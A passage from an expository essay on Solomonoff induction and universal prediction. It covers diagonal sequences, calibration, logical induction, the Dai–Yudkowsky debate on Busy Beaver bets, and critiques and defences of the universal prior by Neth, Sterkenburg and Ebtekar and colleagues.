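R still has a diagonal sequence in the original sense, which has a 0 at every tie instead of leaving the choice to the oracle. No machine with the oracle can produce this sequence, because none can reliably recognise an exact tie. The class contains the fair coin, so by the fifty-percent theorem R's forecasts on the sequence approach 1/2. R also fails the high-low test there, like any other predictor.

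### Calibration on every sequence

Kusum proves that R passes every computable test with continuous weights, on every sequence. This is the result that is missing for the normalised universal prior, and Ebtekar, whose work on convergence came up in Demski's discussion, was one of the project's two mentors. The proof turns Skeptic's bets into a rival predictor. If R gives a 1 probability p, the rival multiplies R's probability for each bit b by

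1 + y w(p)(b − p)

where y is a small number. If p is 0.6, y is 0.5 and the weight is 1, the rival gives a 1 a probability of 0.72 and a 0 a probability of 0.28. The factors by which the rival outdoes R multiply to Skeptic's capital. In defensive forecasting, the forecaster chooses each forecast so that this capital cannot grow. R needs no such precaution. The rival is computable from R's forecasts, so it is in the class, and domination limits the capital to a constant. For the ordinary universal prior this step fails, because a rival built from its forecasts need not be semi-computable.

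The result meets a softened form of Demski's requirement. For example, forecasts between 79 and 81 percent can be given weights that fall to zero at the edges of that range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of 1s ends up arbitrarily close to the range. An opponent can still supply a 0 after every forecast of 79 percent or more, which makes the weighted frequency zero. Against this opponent, R's forecasts must therefore fall so close to the edge of the range, or enter it so rarely, that their total weight stays finite.

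The same method helps with patterns that cover only part of the data. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that the normalised universal prior learns this pattern, but the unnormalised one can fail if someone uses its forecasts to choose the odd bits. A rival to R can follow the rule in even rounds and copy R in odd rounds. The two then differ only in even rounds, where the rival loses nothing, so R's total loss on those rounds is finite. Kusum extends this to rules that hold only with some probability, such as a bit that repeats 90 percent of the time, a case that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had left open for the ordinary predictor.

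All this depends on an oracle that no program can implement, and more than one oracle works for the class. If a machine outputs a 1 exactly when the oracle reports that the machine's probability of a 1 is above 1/2, then probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent. Which one holds depends on the choice of oracle and cannot be determined from data about other machines.

### Sentences about their own price

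Logical induction is a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). The algorithm treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true, and it revises the prices every day. The prices must not allow any efficiently computable trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

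Each strategy specifies how much to buy or sell at every possible price, and the algorithm looks for prices at which the strategies' combined demand is close to zero. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that this requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and demand that is continuous in the price. The day's prices correspond to the forecast in defensive forecasting, and the strategies correspond to Skeptic.

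For each day n there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. *Logical Induction* proves that these prices converge to p. Suppose p = 1/2. If the price is 0.45, the sentence is true, and buying a share makes 0.55. If the price is 0.55, the sentence is false, and selling a share makes 0.55. If either happened infinitely often, some strategy could make unlimited profits.

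A strategy's trades must vary continuously with the price. This rules out a strategy that would profit every day by buying a full share at every price below 1/2 and selling one at every other price. The proof instead uses a strategy that buys a full share on day n if the price is at least 1/n below p, and proportionally less as the price gets closer to p. Its purchases must approach zero, so any shortfall below p must eventually become much smaller than 1/n.

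*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares these sentences to the liar's "this sentence is false", and more closely to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that the execution will come as a surprise. The sentence for p = 1/2 is true if and only if the logical inductor assigns it a price below 1/2 on the day in question. After that day, anyone can compute that price and determine whether the sentence is true, and the sentence's later prices move towards 0 or 1.

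Logical induction protects only against efficient strategies, so it is not guaranteed to learn patterns that take too long to compute. Its calibration results are also weaker than R's in one respect. Without some condition on feedback, the theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, because the proof of one sentence may arrive long after the algorithm has assigned probabilities to many others. In Kusum's setting, each bit arrives before the next forecast, and the error converges.

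### Where the forced values come from

| Predictor | What it has to predict | Probability of a 1, or of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | Its own diagonal sequence | Approaches 1/2 |
| Defensive forecasting with ever narrower bins | Its own diagonal sequence | Approaches 1/2 |
| Reflective oracle | A machine that contradicts the oracle's answer about it | Exactly 1/2 |
| R | A machine that contradicts the oracle's answer about R | Exactly 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds |
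| Logical induction | "My price today is below p" | Approaches p |

These predictors all give values at or near 1/2, but for different reasons. The universal prior has no hypothesis that describes its opponent, and it approaches 1/2 because its mixture includes the fair coin. For a reflective oracle, 1/2 is the only consistent answer, and the oracle needs neither data nor a fair coin to give it. In defensive forecasting and logical induction, a bettor would profit if the forecast stayed well above or below the threshold, so the forecast has to settle close to it. In every case, the value moves with the threshold.

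The cases also differ in whether the bits are random. Every bit of the universal prior's diagonal sequence is fixed, and a machine with a halting oracle could predict nearly all of them. An ordinary program can work out after the fact whether each of the logical inductor's paradoxical sentences was true. But the output of a machine built to contradict a reflective oracle is random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, so a forecast of 1/2 is correct.

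## Whether the universal prior is good enough anyway

The consistent predictors just described either fail to learn some computable patterns or need an oracle that nobody can build. The universal prior, M, is also uncomputable, but it learns every computable pattern, and on its own diagonal sequence it loses only a finite number of bits more than a coin does. In their 2009 discussion, Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that is good enough.

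### What the prior has to beat

Dai and Demski objected that the prior assumes a computable universe. Yudkowsky answered that the prior is only meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution someone could put over the universe. If brains are computable, a person who thinks about uncomputable physics still thinks by a computable process, and the mixture already includes the resulting predictions. M's regret against that person is therefore bounded, whatever the universe is like.

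Dai agreed that, for prediction, coming to believe in uncomputable physics would not help a computable person beat M. But he asked what would happen if the person built a device out of such physics and used it to think. M can learn to rely on the device's answers if they are part of its data, as it would with the aliens' box. If the person consults the device in private, M's data does not include the answers, and its regret may grow without limit.

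Demski pointed out that stronger uncomputable distributions also match every computable reasoner, so Yudkowsky's defence of M applies to them too. He later conceded that any prior a machine uses will be a computable approximation, which cannot dominate Solomonoff's. On this view, asking for a better prior means asking for a version of Solomonoff's with extra properties, such as explicitly recognising a halting oracle when the evidence is good enough.

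### Stating a probability and acting on it

Dai's other complaint was that people have to act, not just state probabilities. The online post *Does Solomonoff always win?* explores this with three games between the universal prior and a computable player. In the first two, the players can express uncertainty, for example by giving probabilities and being scored on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct bit, and the prior can't fall behind by more than a fixed amount. In the third game, as in Dai's, they have to name the next bit, so a sequence designed to defeat the prior can make it wrong every time.

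One participant thought the third game unfair because it magnifies tiny differences, forcing an answer even when the prior effectively favors none. Someone replied that real life can be unfair too, since people sometimes have to choose without knowing the answer.

How much this matters depends on the bets. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar, splits all the money between 0 and 1 in proportion to the forecast, and gets back double the amount placed on the bit that occurs. After n rounds, a gambler who uses the measure μ has 2^n × μ(x) dollars. On M's diagonal sequence, a gambler using M never makes a profit but always keeps at least a fraction c of the dollar, or about a tenth of a cent if c is 2^(−10). By the same reasoning, M's user always has at least a fixed fraction of any computable rival's money, but that fraction can be extremely small. If the regret is 500 bits, the rival has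 2^500 times as much money.

Even in the third game, M's user can limit the errors by guessing at random, choosing each bit with the probability M gives it. If the opponent can't see the draw, the expected number of correct guesses in n rounds of the diagonal sequence is at least n/2 − 3.47, because with this c the shortfalls below 1/2 add up to at most 3.47. But on ordinary data, random guessing does worse than always guessing the likelier bit. If a coin lands on 1 seven times in ten, guessing 1 with probability 0.7 is right only 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for always guessing 1.

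Yudkowsky suspected that arguments like Dai's assume an adversary strictly more intelligent than the predictor, and that the same assumption leads people to randomise. He expected good probabilities to produce good decisions in environments without such an adversary.

Suppose the data come from a computable source, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and M's forecast is off by e. The expected payoff it gives for each action is then within e of the true value, so the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best action. M's errors go to zero with probability one, so the loss per round does too.

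### Probabilities that nobody can compute

That argument needs a limit on the payoffs. Dai's next example had no such limit and used Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take on a blank tape before halting. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No computable function is an upper bound on BB, because we could then compute a bound for any n and determine whether an n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps.

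Dai imagined someone who assigns a probability of 1/BB(100) to a 0 and is offered BB(101) for guessing it correctly. The person can't compute either number, but knows that BB(101) is larger, so they can decide to bet on 0. In general, a computable agent may be able to prove that one action has a higher expected utility than another without calculating either one. Dai concluded that such an agent can use an uncomputable prior and might make better decisions than an agent that uses M.

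However, the person in this example is still within M's mixture. 1/BB(100) is a single fraction, so some program computes it, even if nobody knows which one. The instructions for a 100-state machine take about 1,800 bits, and a program containing the instructions for the longest-running one can find BB(100) by counting its steps. A forecaster who always gives 0 a probability of 1/BB(100) therefore has a weight of very roughly 2^(−2,000) in the mixture. To fall outside the mixture, a forecaster's probabilities would have to depend on infinitely many Busy Beaver numbers.

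Demski preferred to call such probabilities incompletely specified, since any given logic can prove only some facts about them. Dai admitted that his agent would be stuck whenever it couldn't prove either action better, and would then need a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he didn't have.

Dai later noticed a resemblance to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that replaces its own strategy when it finds a proof that another is better. He wanted a machine that would also look for likely improvements it cannot prove. He also doubted that anyone could write down the Gödel machine's starting assumptions about the environment, because they would have to include a formal version of Occam's razor.

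### A bet on Busy Beaver numbers

Yudkowsky had asked for a more natural case, without a superior adversary. Dai offered a sequence of runs of ones, with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, and a single 0 after each run. It begins 101111110, followed by 107 ones and another 0. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whichever bit occurs.

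After the first few runs, a person who knows how the sequence works will always bet on 1. Each payment is tiny, but by the next 0 they add up to about BB(2^(n+1))/2^100. For large n, this is far more than the payment of 1 for a correct bet on 0.

Someone using M will bet on 0 whenever M gives it a probability above 2^(−100). Dai argued that this keeps happening. Once a run has ended, a short program can compute twice the run's length, or three times the square of its length plus 4, and M gives the next run a high enough probability of stopping there that the user bets on 0. The bit is a 1 each time, so the user misses a payment of 2^(−100). Fewer than 2^100 stopping points have programs shorter than 100 bits, so on this reasoning the user loses less than 1 per run. But there are infinitely many runs, and Dai concluded that M does infinitely worse than the person.

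He assumed that M keeps making the same mistake, but that depends on what M can learn from a sequence that no program can produce.

### Learning part of an uncomputable sequence

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that M can pick out a pattern that covers only some of the bits. They were motivated by classification. If images and their labels alternate in the data, a simple rule may determine the labels even though no program could generate the images.

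The theorem concerns rules that look at the data so far and either predict the next bit or abstain. Suppose a program can apply such a rule to every possible string, and the rule is right whenever it makes a prediction. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions, the probability that normalised M assigns to the correct bit in those rounds approaches 1, whatever the other bits are.

The proof compares M with m, where m(y) is the probability that a machine fed coin flips prints exactly y and halts. Let x be the data before a round in which the rule makes a prediction.

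1. Any program that writes x and then the wrong bit breaks the rule for the first time at that bit. Another machine can detect the break and halt there, so M's probability for x followed by the wrong bit is at most a constant times m's.
2. m gives x followed by the wrong bit about the same probability as x followed by the right bit, up to a constant factor, because a short instruction can flip the last bit.
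3. Along every infinite sequence, m becomes negligible compared with M. This was an unpublished result of Steffen Lempp and colleagues.

M's probability for the wrong bit therefore becomes negligible compared with its probability for the right one.

Without normalisation, the probability of the correct bit need not approach 1, as with the repeated bits described earlier. The probability of the wrong bit still approaches 0, because it does so after normalisation, and normalising can only raise it. The remaining probability is that the output stops.

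Dai's stopping points produce rules of this kind. For example, the rule "when the current run is twice as long as the last one, predict another 1" is computable and always correct on his sequence. M's probability for a 0 in those rounds must therefore eventually fall below 2^(−100) and stay there, after which M's user stops losing these bets. The same is true of his other examples. Only finitely many programs are shorter than 100 bits, so M's user loses a finite amount in total to rules of this type.

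The theorem may not cover some stopping points. A program that computes a stopping point from the earlier runs might halt for some histories and not for others, and then the rule built from it is not computable on every string. A time limit solves this for many such programs, because the rule can run each of them for, say, 2^t steps in round t. The remaining programs take longer than any computable limit to output a fairly early round.

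Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules that may never return an answer, but they left the question open. Dai's argument therefore doesn't establish that M's loss is unbounded, although it may be.

Dai also suggested a sequence with more frequent zeros. Each run's length is another Berry number, the least integer that no program of 100 bits or fewer can compute from the earlier lengths. This version doesn't work with the same payoffs. At most 2^100 integers have programs that short, so a run is never much longer than 2^100, and always betting on 1 earns at most about 1 per run, while always betting on 0 earns exactly 1. A threshold of 200 bits would make the example work, but the theorem applies to that sequence too.

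M's own diagonal sequence has no partial patterns of this kind to find, because it is random.

### Whether anyone could produce the diagonal sequence

Yudkowsky's defence works best if no opponent like the one in the diagonal argument exists. But a computable predictor could face such an opponent in a rival who can run its program.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar opponent to argue that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. He imagined a person who wants above all to defy predictions and has the same information and ability to calculate as the predictor. Even if the predictor keeps its prediction secret, this person can work it out and then do something else.

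David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both sides have time to finish their calculations. To predict the person, the predictor must follow all of the person's calculations, including those about the predictor. To defy the prediction, the person must follow all of the predictor's calculations. If the predictor takes a million steps, the person needs more than a million, and a predictor who could follow that person would need more still. Either can therefore have enough time to follow the other, but they cannot both have enough.

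In the bit game too, the side with more computing time has the advantage, but no amount of ordinary computing time is enough against M. An opponent who runs an approximation to M for a fixed time each round and plays the opposite of its prediction is following a program, so M's predictions will come to match the resulting sequence. Chance doesn't help the opponent much either. Suppose a device has a K-bit description that includes its stored data and the probabilities of its random parts. M gives the device a weight of 2^(−K), and it gives the first n bits of its own diagonal sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n). The device therefore produces those n bits with probability at most 2^(K − n). If its description takes a million bits, its chance of producing the first 1,000,100 bits of the sequence is at most 2^(−100).

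If physics is computable, apart from chance events with computable probabilities, nobody should expect to meet a long stretch of M's diagonal sequence. But this protection depends on nobody being able to compute M. With a device that output M's forecasts, anyone could produce the sequence by doing the opposite of each one. Because no such device exists, people have to use computable predictors, which ordinary opponents can defeat.

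### A dilemma about approximations

Supporters of the universal prior often treat it as an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff called it a kind of "gold standard" for induction. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that this defence conflicts with another defence of the prior.

The other defence addresses the complaint that M depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten zeros, one machine may make "all zeros" the simpler hypothesis, while another, which Neth calls "gruesome", makes "ten zeros, then ones" simpler. The usual reply is that the choice doesn't matter in the long run. Any two versions of M dominate each other, so each assigns probability 1 to their probabilities for all future events converging as both are updated on the same data.

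Computable approximations need not converge in this way. Each gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, but another may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, a fair-coin predictor has all zeros as its diagonal sequence, while a second predictor gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to all zeros. After ten zeros, the second gives a probability of about 0.999 to the zeros continuing for ever. The fair-coin predictor gives this a probability of zero, however many zeros have appeared. If the data really are all zeros, which initially had a probability of one half under the second predictor, more evidence drives the two towards complete disagreement.

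Neth concludes that supporters of the universal prior must either recommend approximations, and give up the claim that the arbitrary choices behind them will stop mattering, or insist on convergence and be left with a prior that nobody can use. They could escape this choice by allowing only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but all of these would then rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which M was meant to avoid.

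Someone might say instead that M gives their real probabilities and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could adopt M as a prior, but doubts that a physical agent can represent or act on an uncomputable prior.

When two approximations disagree, nobody has to choose between them, because the loss of an equal mixture never exceeds either one's by more than 1 bit. But the mixture is also computable, so another approximation may disagree with it for ever.

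Sterkenburg is more sceptical about the ideal itself. Given any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine for which that predictor counts as a time-limited approximation to M, so saying that a field such as machine learning is moving towards M describes no particular direction. The advice to approximate M means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. It doesn't show which approximation will work better in the near future, and every approximation lacks the universal reliability that made M attractive.

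He also doubts that M's success has much to do with simplicity. Feeding universal machines other random sources instead of fair coin flips produces the same priors, and short programs then need not be the most probable. The proof that M learns every computable pattern uses only domination.

One could still present M as the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, since it learns every computable pattern and a program can at least approximate it. Sterkenburg thinks it would be just as fair to say that M satisfies neither condition properly. He concludes that if both conditions are required, there is no universal prediction method. Every usable method makes restrictive assumptions, and he thinks it would be better to study those assumptions than to aim at universality.

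### The case for universal induction in 2026

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026), Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland defend M against critics including Neth and Sterkenburg. They agree that every method needs assumptions that the data can't supply. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in that range, and the data show that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible values.

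If a function leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), computed modulo 19, fits equally well and sends 0 to 9. Experience with earlier problems doesn't settle which function is right, because applying that experience to a new problem is itself an induction.

Ebtekar and colleagues favour what is accessible to the person making the prediction over what is simple in an absolute sense. Someone with an internet connection can fetch the text of *Hamlet* with a short command, however long the play is. They therefore give the universal machine a second input, q, containing all the information the person already has, including any programming languages. The resulting prior, M^q, favours programs that are short for someone who has q.

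Their main theorem bounds the regret of M^q against any predictor p in the mixture. Let M^(p,q) be the prior of someone who has both q and the full code of p. Then, up to a constant,

regret of M^q against p on x ≤ log(M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x))

The right side is the number of bits that access to p's code would save in predicting x. Someone who has p's code can run it, so M^(p,q) gives x at least a fixed fraction of the probability p does. Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms proves the bound.

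This improves on the older bound, which depended on the length of p. Suppose p contains a billion random bits that have nothing to do with the data. The older bound allows a regret of about a billion bits, while the new one allows only a few, because those random bits are of no use in predicting x. The new bound holds for any data, including a sequence chosen by an adversary. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that a rival can do much better than M^q only if its code already contains information about the data that q lacks. They don't claim that M^q will predict well. Their claim is a more precise form of Yudkowsky's defence.

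It also weakens one side of Neth's dilemma. If the right language is whatever the person has access to, two people with different information should have different priors, and M's supporters no longer need long-run convergence to justify the difference. The other side remains, because M^q is uncomputable and two approximations to it can disagree forever, even for the same q.

Whether M^q is a useful ideal is partly an empirical question. Ebtekar and colleagues cite early evidence that neural networks favour functions with short programs, and experiments that trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction on the output of random programs. They say it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to all short programs. Sterkenburg had already considered a similar finding that the random starting settings of some networks favour functions a standard compression method can shorten. He thinks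 this is a particular bias that happens to suit much real data, and that calling it an approximation to a universal prior explains nothing further.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that general-purpose AI systems could aim for a bound like theirs, at least against rivals with far smaller computing budgets. That would not cover a diagonal opponent, which needs about as much computing time as the predictor. They acknowledge that adding such opponents to the mixture makes the predictor much slower without removing the problem.
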